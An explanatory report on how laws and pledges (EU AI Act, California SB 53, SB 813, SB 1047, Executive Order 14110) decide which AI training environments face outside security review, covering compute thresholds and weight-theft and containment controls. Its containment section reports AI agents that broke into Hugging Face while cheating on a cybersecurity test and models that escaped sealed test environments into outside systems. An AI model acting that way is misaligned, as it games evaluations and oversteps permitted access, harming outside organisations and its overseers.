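# Which AI Training Environments Must Undergo Outside Security Review

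## What a security review of AI training covers

Developers of the largest AI models train them on clusters of specialised chips, usually over weeks or months. This produces a very large file of numbers, called the weights, and anyone who copies that file has the model. In an external security review, people independent of the developer examine the controls that protect the weights and the machines around them. Some laws, bills and company pledges call for roughly this kind of outside check, but they differ considerably in what they cover.

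Suppose a developer trains a very large model in its own data centre, uses it for internal research and never releases it. No customer sees the model, no cloud company hosts it, and no product launch prompts anyone to ask for test results. Who outside the company must review how it ran the training depends on how the applicable rule defines a few terms, most of which come from the way developers build models.

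### The stages of training and where they run

A training run is one continuous effort to produce or improve a model by adjusting its weights. It normally begins with pretraining, in which the model processes an enormous amount of text and other data while software adjusts the weights to gradually improve the model's predictions of each next fragment. Pretraining takes thousands of chips connected by very fast links. During pretraining, the model has no tools and does not need to contact anything outside the cluster.

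Reinforcement learning comes later. The model attempts tasks, such as repairing a program, a scoring procedure grades the attempts, and the software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. For many of these tasks, the model needs a computer on which it can run commands, and sometimes a connection to other services. Developers therefore run copies of the model on large numbers of small, supposedly isolated machines around the training cluster. For testing, staff load a saved copy of the weights, known as a checkpoint, onto separate machines and measure what the model can do, sometimes with its safeguards switched off.

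Here, "training environment" means all of these machines, with their networks, software and tools. (Researchers also call a single reinforcement learning task an "environment".) One run may pass through several environments with different owners and controls, and each move can leave another copy of the weights behind. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, lists five settings that need protection: model training, research on trained models, internal deployment, public access through a programming interface, and installation on another organisation's premises. The developer in the example uses only the first three.

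The size of a training run is its training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations it performs, counted in FLOP. Machine speed is measured in FLOP/s, the number of operations a machine can perform each second. A cluster that sustains 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP/s would take a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days, to complete a run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. A rule can set a compute threshold on either quantity, and the choice can change which companies it covers.

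### Owned, leased and shared machines

Private infrastructure covers data centres that a developer owns and those it leases for its sole use. For example, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has contracted for all the computing capacity at SpaceXAI's Colossus 1. Renting part of a cloud that other customers share does not count as private infrastructure.

When a developer rents computing power, the cloud company knows roughly how much capacity it uses and controls the building where the work runs. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* describes a possible reporting system that builds on this knowledge. A developer would notify its government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and the provider of the computing power would check that notice before granting access. If the developer owns the machines, it is also the provider, so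 it would be checking its own notice. The board says that self-reporting does not replace external oversight. It also points out that developers can rent data-centre capacity in other jurisdictions to get around verification that relies on location, so leasing can put a training run out of view too.

A developer may also give a checkpoint, or remote access to one, to a contractor that builds tests and runs them on its own machines. The model then works in an environment that the developer neither owns nor configures, and a review limited to the developer's buildings would miss that environment.

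### Theft and containment

Reviewers check whether outsiders or employees could steal the model's weights, and whether the model could reach systems its developer never meant it to access (a containment failure).

The case for guarding weights is that training a model costs far more than running a stolen copy. In 2024, RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief with the weights would need only the model's design, which the weights may reveal, and computing power, which RAND then put at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (word fragments). RAND identified 38 ways to steal weights, in nine categories that range from unpatched software and exposed passwords to bribery and armed break-ins. It found evidence that attackers had already used the vast majority of them, though mostly against targets other than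 AI developers.

Evidence on containment is more recent and comes from testing. Tom's Guide, in *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, reported that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. Anthropic has disclosed that Claude models got out of supposedly sealed test environments onto the open internet, and from there into the real systems of outside organisations. These cases are weak evidence about pretraining, where the model has no tools to misuse. Reinforcement learning seems closer to testing, since it also gives a model a computer and a score to maximise.

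RAND's study covers only the theft, copying and mimicry of weights, so its list of controls can't be applied unchanged to containment. A reviewer examines much the same five things for weight security and containment, but asks different questions about them.

**Access rights.** To assess protection against theft, the reviewer needs a list of every person and program that can read the weights, with a reason for each. RAND's stricter measures let staff work with the weights only through software that makes copying hard, and call for more than one person to approve sensitive operations. To assess containment, the reviewer needs to know which commands the model can run, which accounts it can use, and whether anyone has left passwords or keys where its processes can read them.

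**Network boundaries.** The reviewer has to establish which outside addresses the environment can reach, including through indirect routes such as a service for downloading software. Limiting the volume of outgoing data is not enough. One of RAND's measures is a hardware cap on the rate at which data can leave, which helps protect model weights. The weights of the largest models run to terabytes, and RAND considers their size an advantage for defenders because bulk copying is easier to notice or block. The cap would do little for containment, since a model that sends one short request to an outside server has already crossed the boundary.

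**Logging.** Records of who accessed the weights help investigators trace a theft, provided the thief cannot edit them. To check containment, reviewers also need a record of each command the model ran. METR, a non-profit research group that has examined incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, proposes to study transcripts, interview employees and look at the training conditions that might have encouraged the model's behaviour, according to Tom's Guide. If the developer kept only the final scores, there would be no transcripts to study.

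**Staff.** The experts RAND interviewed generally agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk. A later RAND study, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), extended the concern from model weights to the techniques behind a model. A company can keep its weights on a few guarded servers, but the study noted that the techniques are also found in code, documents, conversations and people's heads. Its participants rated human intelligence threats, such as recruiting an employee, as highly feasible even for the weakest class of attacker. To assess containment, the reviewer would want to know who receives an alert overnight and whether that person has the authority to stop the run.

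**The physical site.** Guards, visitor records and searches for planted devices all help protect against theft. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that can give an attacker full remote control of a computer. The site matters less for containment, though an inspection can show whether a network the developer describes as isolated has a cable leading out of it. In a shared cloud, the building belongs to someone else, so the reviewer may have to accept the provider's documents instead of visiting.

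### Checks with similar names

Companies and journalists use "audit", "evaluation" and "security testing" loosely, which causes a good deal of confusion about who has checked what. The table separates five activities.

| Check | Who carries it out | What it examines |
|---|---|---|
| External security review | People independent of the developer | The controls around the systems, staff and sites that hold a model |
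| Internal audit | The developer's own employees | Whatever the company assigns, possibly the same controls |
| Penetration test | Specialists, in-house or hired, who attack a system with permission | Whether they can get through an agreed target in the time available |
| Model evaluation | The developer or outsiders | What a model can do or tends to do |
| Compliance audit | Usually an outside auditor | Whether the company did what its safety policy, or a law, requires |

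*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) uses some of these words more broadly. In that paper, "evaluation" includes studying the organisation that runs a model, and "verification" means confirming one particular claim, such as a figure for training compute. An audit can combine both, and the paper recommends that it cover the whole company.

Internal audits carry the least risk to secrecy because they give nobody new access to sensitive material, but they are less independent than outside reviews. Brundage and colleagues argue that the Boeing 737 MAX disasters exposed the risks of excessive self-certification under commercial pressure.

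An independent penetration test can leave out training entirely. In 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body, attacked ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer on a user's behalf. Its experts found two previously unknown flaws and at first thought them useless to an attacker. They then combined the flaws with a technique for hijacking the agent, and the resulting attack worked about half the time, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). A checklist would probably have missed that combination, which is the best argument for this kind of test. But because the target was a product, the result could not show how OpenAI stores its model weights.

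Model evaluation is the check that people most often mistake for a security review. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested how each other's models behaved, including whether they would help plan a terrorist attack and how often they refused to answer to avoid making a false statement. The results are useful, but the tests did not require anyone to examine a computing cluster, although The Decoder's headline, *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests*, suggested an inspection of defences.

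Compliance audits have a different limit, because the auditor checks only whether the developer follows its safety policy. If the policy commits the developer to little, or omits the machines used for reinforcement learning, the developer can comply fully and leave those machines unexamined.

Suppose the developer from the opening example also sells access to an older model. Outside specialists try to break into the public service and fail, and an outside laboratory measures the older model's abilities and finds nothing alarming. Both findings are correct, but neither team had any reason to check the research server where several hundred employees can read checkpoints of the unreleased model.

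Brundage and colleagues name both halves of this mistake. "Boundary mismatch" means that a company defends its public interface well but leaves its training infrastructure or weight storage exposed. "Portfolio blindness" means that an audit covers the most visible model but misses a riskier one elsewhere in the company. They note that at least two leading developers have lost AI research secrets to theft. Those thefts show that internal defenses can fail, but not that an audit had wrongly cleared either company. The pattern fits what Brundage and colleagues found in December 2025, when most outside assessors had only an ordinary user's access and concentrated on technical systems, often just the models.

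Outsiders who work on a live training run may not be reviewing its security. In autumn 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including METR, and offered access to checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems. METR's part concerns OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, as ITPro reported in *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. This access is far deeper than a test of a finished product gives, and the work on monitoring bears directly on containment. But the assignments ITPro describes deal with alignment (whether a model pursues the aims its developers intended), monitoring and other safeguards, so someone else would have to check physical security, such as the locks on the server room.

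### Three decisions that fix a rule's scope

A law or pledge on outside review has to specify which developers and training runs it covers. It could use a compute threshold. Brundage and colleagues prefer to go by capability and include any general-purpose system no more than a year behind the best. The law or pledge must also specify whether the duty begins when a developer uses a model internally or only when it offers the model to others. That choice determines whether the developer in the example is covered.

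Which of RAND's five settings reviewers examine depends on what the rule covers. If it covers deployed products, they would examine the public interface and perhaps customers' premises. A rule about protecting weights would require them to examine the systems that hold the weights during training, research and internal use, and arguably a contractor's machines.

The remaining decision is which facilities to exempt. An exemption explicitly removes a duty that would otherwise apply, for example through a clause stating that facilities under a developer's sole control need no outside review. A definitional gap leaves the same facility out without any such clause. If a rule requires companies that rent computing power to others to arrange a review, it doesn't cover a developer with its own data centre and no tenants, whether or not the drafters intended that. Legislators can debate an exemption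 and remove it, but they may not notice a definitional gap until someone compares the definitions with an actual cluster.

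## How rules decide which training runs count

Most rules for the largest AI models apply above a certain amount of training compute, so comparing a rule's definitions with an actual cluster usually begins with arithmetic. Other rules depend on the cluster's capacity, the developer's revenue or research spending, or whether the developer has released the model. Several rules combine two of these tests.

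### Measuring a run

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model (one that can do many kinds of task) poses "systemic risk" once its training compute exceeds 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. Its developer then takes on extra duties, including cybersecurity. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give a formula that starts from the hardware:

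> training compute = chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilisation × seconds

Peak FLOP/s is a chip's theoretical maximum speed. Utilisation is the share of that speed the chip reaches in practice, since chips spend part of their time waiting for data and for one another. The Commission uses a peak of 989 trillion FLOP/s for Nvidia's H100 chip, which rounds to 10<sup>15</sup>. Its examples assume 50% utilisation, while the examples below assume 40%.

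Suppose a developer runs 100,000 chips for 90 days, and each chip performs 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations per second. Ninety days contain about 7.8 million seconds, so the run uses about 3.1 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. Another developer runs 20,000 of the same chips for 60 days and uses about 4.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. The smaller run is above the EU's threshold but below the 10<sup>26</sup> threshold in several US rules, so its developer could have duties in Europe and none in California for the same model.

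The Commission also accepts an estimate based on the model's size and the amount of training data. For many language models, training compute is roughly 6 × parameters × training tokens, where the parameters are essentially the model's weights. A model with 500 billion parameters and 33 trillion training tokens comes to about 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. An outsider who knew both numbers could check a developer's claim without seeing the cluster, but developers of the largest models now seldom publish either.

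Developers may estimate training compute by any method they judge accurate to within 30%. A developer that estimates 8 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP could therefore have used slightly more than 10<sup>25</sup> and still have made a reasonable estimate. The Commission expects developers that start below the threshold to keep tracking their total and to notify the Commission if they cross it.

A rule based on a compute threshold can cover a training run wherever it takes place and whoever owns the machines, but it misses a capable model trained with less compute than the threshold.

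### Capacity, revenue and release

A capacity trigger applies to the computing cluster, not the training run. The usual figure is a theoretical maximum of 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP/s, which the 100,000-chip cluster reaches exactly. It can alert a government before training starts, even if the owner never declares a run. The trigger also covers clusters that only run models for customers, because those need many of the same chips.

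Its weakness is that a smaller cluster can do the same amount of computation by running for longer. The 20,000-chip cluster has a peak of 2 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP/s, a fifth of the trigger. At 40% utilisation it sustains 8 × 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP/s and passes 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP after about 145 days. A developer could wait that long, although five months is a long time in a competitive industry.

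| Run | Peak capacity (FLOP/s) | Training compute (FLOP) | Above 10<sup>25</sup>? | Above 10<sup>26</sup>? | At 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP/s? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 chips, 90 days | 10<sup>20</sup> | 3.1 × 10<sup>26</sup> | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 20,000 chips, 60 days | 2 × 10<sup>19</sup> | 4.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> | Yes | No | No |
| 20,000 chips, 145 days | 2 × 10<sup>19</sup> | Just over 10<sup>26</sup> | Yes | Yes | No |

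Revenue triggers separate large companies from small ones. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier models, sets its threshold at $500 million in annual revenue. Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) explains, but the threshold exempts start-ups from the heavier obligations. A laboratory with billions from investors and no products on sale could also stay below the threshold while training an enormous model. A test of research spending would cover that laboratory, and Anthropic's proposal for federal rules considers spending as well as revenue.

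*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) calls generic developer-level thresholds "generally undesirable" in the current AI landscape. One difficulty is that a company's size reveals little about any particular model. A large retailer, for example, may train only modest systems.

Rules triggered by a model's release are simple to apply because everyone can see when a product goes on sale. The AI Act places its duties on providers that put a model on the EU market, and its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before that point. Whether this exclusion covers a model that its developer uses internally for years is disputed. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, argues that companies cannot assume it does. She points to OpenAI's finding that an internal-only research model had the broadest confirmed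 role in the Hugging Face break-in.

Release is a late point to begin a security review, because a thief can copy the weights as soon as they exist, and a model can break out of its test environment months before anyone decides whether to release it.

### Executive Order 14110

The United States combined a run trigger and a capacity trigger in Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025. The order required the Secretary of Commerce to demand reports under the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over industry for national defence (Federal Register, 2023).

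Companies that were developing the most powerful models, or showed an intent to, had to describe their current and planned training to the government, including its physical and cybersecurity protections. They also had to report who owned and held the model weights, how they protected the weights, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to draw dangerous behaviour out of a model. Until official testing guidance arrived, companies had to include their results on matters such as biological weapons, software vulnerabilities and a model's ability to copy itself.

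Until the Secretary set other conditions, these duties applied to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was 10<sup>23</sup>, a thousand times lower. The difference suggests that the drafters found a given amount of compute more worrying in biology than in other fields.

Separately, anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large cluster would have to report its existence, location and total computing power. This covered a company's own data centre as well as a cloud provider's. However, a cluster counted only if its machines were in a single data centre, had network links of over 100 gigabits per second, and had a theoretical peak of at least 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP/s. Two sites with 60,000 chips each would have a combined peak of 1.2 × 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP/s, but neither would meet the definition. The order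 also did not specify the numerical precision at which to calculate the peak, and many AI chips run faster at lower precision.

The order also required the Secretary to propose regulations under which American cloud companies would report any foreign person who used their machines to train a large model. Under the interim definition, a model counted as large only if its training both used more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and ran on a cluster above the capacity line. The 145-day run in the table would therefore have fallen under the reporting rule for developers but not the one for cloud companies.

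The order did not exempt companies for owning their machines, but it relied on companies' own reports to the government. No independent reviewer had to confirm that the protections existed, so the government would have learned what developers claimed about their security but little about whether the claims were true.

### SB 1047

California's legislature went further in 2024 with SB 1047, which would have required a yearly outside audit, but Governor Newsom vetoed it. The bill's definitions still show how much depends on small choices. AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) contains the text.

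The bill applied to a "covered model", meaning one that took more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train, at a cost of over $100 million. A model also counted if someone made it by fine-tuning a covered model (training it further on additional data) with at least 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, at a cost of over $10 million. From 2027, a state agency could have changed the compute thresholds.

Developers had to calculate the cost at average cloud prices, whatever they had paid, even if they already owned the chips. But the cost condition would have exempted large runs as computing got cheaper. With the chips in the earlier examples, 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP takes about 69 million chip-hours. If the market price fell below roughly $1.44 per chip-hour, a run of that size would cost less than $100 million and the bill would no longer cover it. The $100 million threshold would also have risen each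 year with inflation.

Before training began, the developer would have needed reasonable administrative, technical and physical protections against unauthorised access, including by sophisticated attackers, and the ability to shut down training promptly. From January 2026, it would also have had to hire a third-party auditor every year to check compliance with these and other duties. The auditor would have had to assess the developer's internal controls and would have been allowed to see unredacted material as necessary. The developer would have had to publish a redacted copy of the auditor's report and give the state's attorney general the full version on request.

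A compliance audit usually checks only whether a company followed its own policy. SB 1047 partly avoided this limit because the statute itself imposed the security duty. The audit would have covered the protections around training, although the statute's word "reasonable" left plenty of room for argument about what those protections should be.

The bill also covered unreleased models. Developers would have had to assess a model's risks before using it for anything beyond training, evaluation or legal compliance, so a company could not have used an unreleased model in its other research without assessing it first. The bill expressly exempted cases where its requirements would strictly conflict with a federal contract, but it had no exemption for private infrastructure.

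The duties for people who operated computing clusters were different. When a customer used enough computing power to train a covered model, the operator had to:

- collect the customer's identity, payment details and business purpose;
- assess whether the customer intended to train such a model;
- keep access records, and hold its own compliance records for seven years;
- be able to shut down the customer's resources.

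These checks would not have applied to a developer that trained on its own cluster, because it had no customer. The gap was narrow, since the developer would still have needed the audit, but no second company would have had its own record of how much computing power the run used. The bill improved on the executive order in one way, by leaving the words "single datacenter" out of its definition of a cluster, so two buildings with a fast enough link might have counted together.

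### What goes into the total

The size of a run also depends on which operations the developer has to count. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) discussed whether regulators should count pretraining alone or add fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other later work. The choice mattered little when pretraining used nearly all the compute, but developers now do very large reinforcement learning runs, and counting them could put a model over a regulatory threshold.

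The executive order did not specify which training runs count. A recital in the AI Act, part of the text that explains the law's purpose, counts pretraining, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. The Commission's guidelines are more detailed but not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

| Use of computing power | Does it count under the Commission's guidelines? |
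|---|---|
| Pretraining, fine-tuning and any other updates to the weights | Yes |
| Generating private synthetic data, including samples the developer discards | Yes |
| Training earlier weights that the developer reuses or merges | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Model evaluations and red-teaming | No |
| Experiments that only teach the researchers something | No |
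| Training a separate model that scores answers | No |
| Training the parent model used in distillation | No |

Synthetic data is text or other material that a model produces for use in training. If a developer generates 100 private samples and keeps the best ten, it must count the computing power used to generate all 100. Computing power used to generate public data doesn't count, because that data may be impossible to distinguish from everything else online. As written, this exception seems to let a developer lower its total by publishing its synthetic data.

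In reinforcement learning, the computing power used for every update to the weights counts toward the total. The model also uses a great deal of computing power to generate the attempts that software then grades, which the Commission's list does not mention. The Commission's general rule of including whatever contributes to the model's capabilities and its treatment of discarded samples both suggest that this computing power counts too, but a developer that wanted a lower total could still argue that it doesn't.

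Distillation is harder to deal with. A developer uses a large parent model to train a smaller student, which can acquire much of the parent's ability. Suppose the parent took 3.1 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP and the student took 8 × 10<sup>24</sup>, including the compute used to generate training data with the parent, which puts the student below the EU's threshold. If the developer releases both, the rule covers the parent. If it releases only the student, it can argue that the student used too little compute and that the parent never reached the market.

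One possible reply is that the guidelines treat all later development by the same company as part of one model's lifecycle, which starts with the large pretraining run. They also list distillation among the techniques that make it hard to separate one model from the next. This fits poorly with the exclusion of the parent's compute, and it isn't clear which passage would take precedence.

Splitting a run raises a similar problem. Suppose the developer with 20,000 chips trains for 60 days, saves the weights, and later continues from them for 90 days. The stages use about 4.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> and 6.2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. Their total just passes 10<sup>26</sup>, but a rule that counted each stage separately would not cover the model. The EU's cumulative count includes both stages, as well as the compute from copies trained separately and then merged.

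SB 1047 was less explicit. It covered a fine-tuned model only if the starting model was already covered, and the model produced by the first stage alone would not have been. However, the bill defined fine-tuning only for covered models and their derivatives, so the second stage was arguably ordinary training that counted toward the total.

The EU applies a different test when another company does the later training. That company generally becomes responsible as a provider only if its modification uses more than a third of the original model's compute, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. A company could add 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP to a model that took 10<sup>26</sup> and stay below that threshold, even though the addition alone is three times the EU's systemic-risk threshold. The original developer would keep its duties but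 might have no access to the environment where the later training took place.

### Compute as a measure of danger

The best argument for compute thresholds is that developers can estimate a large run's total compute before they know what the model will be able to do, because they have to reserve the chips in advance. The AI Act relies on this by requiring a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold, which can be before training ends. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, proposed requiring notification when the developer commits resources to pretraining. A security reviewer could then examine the training environment before it held anything worth stealing.

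Compute is also a more objective measure than a judgement about danger. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which favours limits that could halt training, argues that evaluations are unsuitable as the main threshold because they cannot account for every risk. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) treats compute thresholds as a way to flag runs for an audit beforehand and describes 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP as an emerging standard.

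Critics reply that training compute is a poor guide to risk. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites the researcher Hooker, who calls the relationship between compute and risk "highly uncertain and rapidly changing". Better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less compute, so over time more capable models fall below a fixed threshold. The California report adds that models for different kinds of data use vastly different amounts of compute, and that training compute does not reflect how widely people use a model.

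A developer can also improve results after training by letting a model work for longer on each question. *Beyond Training* (2026) compared existing threshold regimes and found that none attached a duty to this later use of compute. It lists the methods that Pistillo and Villalobos identified for reaching frontier ability below a training threshold: letting a model work for longer, fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, and expanding a model.

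*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) describes how capacity triggers tied to one building would become less useful as reinforcement learning grew. Reinforcement learning needs fewer exchanges of updates between machines than other training, so developers can spread it more easily across separate sites.

The EU's threshold has drawn complaints that it covers too many models. In July 2025, Bertuzzi reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted a higher figure to ease the burden on local companies. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that, by April 2026, tens of models looked likely to pass 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP within months and the Commission had not committed to an update.

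These criticisms are stronger against using compute to decide that a model is dangerous than against using it to decide which models to examine first. To correct mistakes, the AI Act lets a developer above the compute threshold argue that its model does not match the most advanced ones, and lets the Commission designate a model below the threshold. But the Commission can only designate a model it knows exists, and it is least likely to know about one that the developer trains privately and never releases.

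The California report also lists outside verification as a strength of compute thresholds, because whoever operates or monitors a computing facility may be able to confirm a developer's figure. This check fails when the developer owns the cluster, because every number in the formula comes from its own records. Reporting 35% utilisation instead of 40% would lower the total by an eighth, and nobody outside the company would have the logs to dispute it.

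## What laws in force require outsiders to review

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have all passed laws that make the largest AI developers plan for severe risks and report on them. Only Illinois requires independent audits, which start in 2028. The EU's AI Act most directly requires developers to protect training infrastructure, but it normally leaves them to check their own protections.

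The table compares these laws, along with California's recent measures on auditors and the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act.

| Measure | Who is covered? | Is outside review mandatory? | Does it reach training security? | Does it apply before release? | Date of effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Developers of models above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, with more duties above $500 million in revenue | No | Large developers must describe how they protect unreleased weights | Yes | January 2026 |
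| California SB 813 | Organisations that assess AI risks | No | Only if a developer agrees to it | Only if a developer agrees to it | Signed September 2026; criteria due May 2027 |
| California AB 1405 | AI auditors | No | Only if a developer agrees to it | Only if a developer agrees to it | Signed September 2026; registry work due December 2027 |
| California Executive Order N-9-26 | State agencies | No | No duty on developers | No duty on developers | September 2026 |
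| New York RAISE Act | Large developers, on the Californian model | No | Through the developer's published framework | Yes | January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large developers, on the Californian model | Yes, every year | Through the developer's framework, which must address cybersecurity | Yes, though audits follow the calendar | January 2027; audits from January 2028 |
| EU AI Act | Providers of models with systemic risk on the EU market | No, but the Commission can investigate | Yes, including physical infrastructure | Yes, for models intended for the market | August 2025; enforcement from August 2026 |
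| EU Code of Practice | Companies that sign it | Only when in-house expertise is insufficient | Yes | Yes, for the same models | Available since July 2025 |

### California's SB 53

SB 53 covers any developer that has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. The law therefore applies from the start of a run, whoever owns the machines and even if the developer never releases the model. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety policy, known in the law as a frontier AI framework.

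The framework must describe how the developer protects unreleased model weights from theft or tampering by insiders or outsiders, how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and how it manages the risks of using its models internally. Large developers must send summaries of their internal-use risk assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services, according to the legislative digest that Sidley reproduces.

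These duties would apply to the developer from the opening example if its revenue were high enough. It would have to publish its approach to securing the research server and tell the state what risks it saw in using the model internally, but no outsider would have to look at the server. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* explains that when a large developer releases a model, it must disclose how far it involved third-party evaluators in assessing the risks. A developer that used none can comply by disclosing that.

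The law prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. The penalty gives developers a reason to be accurate, but the attorney general can act only if someone notices a false statement. If the statement is about the security of a private cluster, that person would probably be an employee, so the law's whistleblower protections are important.

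An earlier version of SB 53 would have required independent audits starting in 2030. To address opponents' concerns, legislators removed that requirement, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. They also raised the revenue threshold for large developers.

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that, without a robust requirement for third-party verification, the state may enforce the law only in fairly egregious cases. This seems especially likely for weight security. An attorney general can compare a company's framework with a publicly known incident, but if too many employees can read a checkpoint, there may be no public sign of the problem until someone steals the weights.

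### How California is implementing SB 53

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, takes a more favourable view of SB 53. The report, whose lead writer is Scott Singer, presents the law mainly as a way to gather evidence. Legislators risk fixing ineffective rules in place if they act too early and leaving the public exposed to serious harm if they wait. Because companies have much of the technical knowledge, the law relies on them to design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence behind them. Government bodies can then verify the companies' claims.

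According to the report, several basic questions about implementing SB 53 remain open a year after it passed, including which companies the policy should cover, how much detail a framework needs, and how officials should sort through incident reports. The report says California's early decisions will probably shape how the state manages AI risks for years. It says the same questions matter elsewhere, and that SB 53 has already inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois.

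Detailed security claims are easier to check. If a developer writes only that it "restricts access to model weights", the claim would be hard to disprove even if hundreds of employees had access. An official could test a statement of who can read the weights, from which machines, and with whose approval against access records.

Carnegie's researchers call SB 53 a critical first step but say California still needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and assessment. They also want the government to receive enough information about serious incidents and to prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. So even these sympathetic researchers consider the verification half of "trust but verify" unfinished. One writer of the Carnegie report has since joined California's Office of Emergency Services, another has joined Anthropic, and one of its advisers has moved to OpenAI.

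### Rules for auditors, without a duty to hire one

In September 2026, California began building a supply of qualified auditors when Governor Newsom signed SB 813. The law creates an official status for independent verification organisations (IVOs), auditors that the state recognises as competent to assess AI risks. It requires the state's Government Operations Agency to publish application requirements and criteria for IVOs, and to write procedures for suspending them or ending their status (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). When writing these procedures, the agency must consider conflicts of interest, false statements in audit reports and lapses in cybersecurity. An auditor's security matters because a thief could use its files to find weaknesses in a developer's defences.

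SB 813 states that it does not require anyone who develops, deploys or operates an AI model to hire an independent verification organization or undergo an audit. There was no duty to be audited in the first place, so this is not an exemption. Companies are free to refuse an audit whether they train on their own machines or rented ones.

The law gives developers a modest reason to volunteer for an audit. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, evidence that an audit followed a recognised standard is relevant, though it does not settle the case. A developer might decide that this protection is worth the cost of an audit, but it would probably see more value in auditing a product with millions of users than a research cluster unknown to outsiders.

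SB 813 leaves some doubt about how much of training a voluntary audit would cover. It defines an audit as an assessment of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. SB 53, a state law, deals with weight security, so an auditor could examine those protections. However, when the agency sets its criteria for IVOs, it must consider their competence with a system or model "in operation". A model that staff use internally is arguably in operation, but one still in pretraining probably isn't. The agency could clear this up by asking applicants to show that they know how to assess training environments.

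The public may learn little from these audits about individual developers. Each IVO must send the agency and the legislature an annual report on its methods and on changes to its governance and funding that affect its independence. The statute does not require the IVO to include its findings about the companies it examined.

The IVO may accept payment from the company it assesses, at reasonable market rates, if the payment does not depend on the result. This prevents the most direct financial pressure, but an auditor may still want the company to hire it again. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI developers, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

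AB 1405, which Newsom signed at the same time, creates a state registry of AI auditors. It also sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity, CIO Dive reported. The registry may help developers find a suitable auditor, but they can still decide whether to look for one.

Newsom then moved up deadlines under both laws with an executive order on 18 September. *Executive Order N-9-26* (State of California, 2026) requires the Government Operations Agency to publish its requirements and criteria for IVOs by 1 May 2027, eight months before SB 813's deadline. The agency must complete the corresponding preparations for the auditor registry by 1 December 2027.

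The order also told the agency to study several changes to state law. One would require large developers to embed IVOs in their laboratories for periodic audits and evaluations. Another would require independent verification of developers' safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments. Together, these would fill much of the gap in SB 53, but the order put no new duty on developers and required the agency only to study whether the changes were feasible and likely to work.

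### California's November recommendations

In November 2026, the agency recommended that the state set baseline standards and require independent testing and verification through every stage of training, development and deployment, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). A law along these lines would require developers to undergo review, starting before there was a product to test.

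UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reported that licensed IVOs would turn the state's standards into tests and assess models on an ongoing basis. They would have sufficient access to the models and give regulators unredacted findings. CalMatters reported that the agency also suggested state officials, rather than the companies, might assign auditors to evaluations. That would address the pressure Saurous described, because an auditor would no longer depend on the company for its next job.

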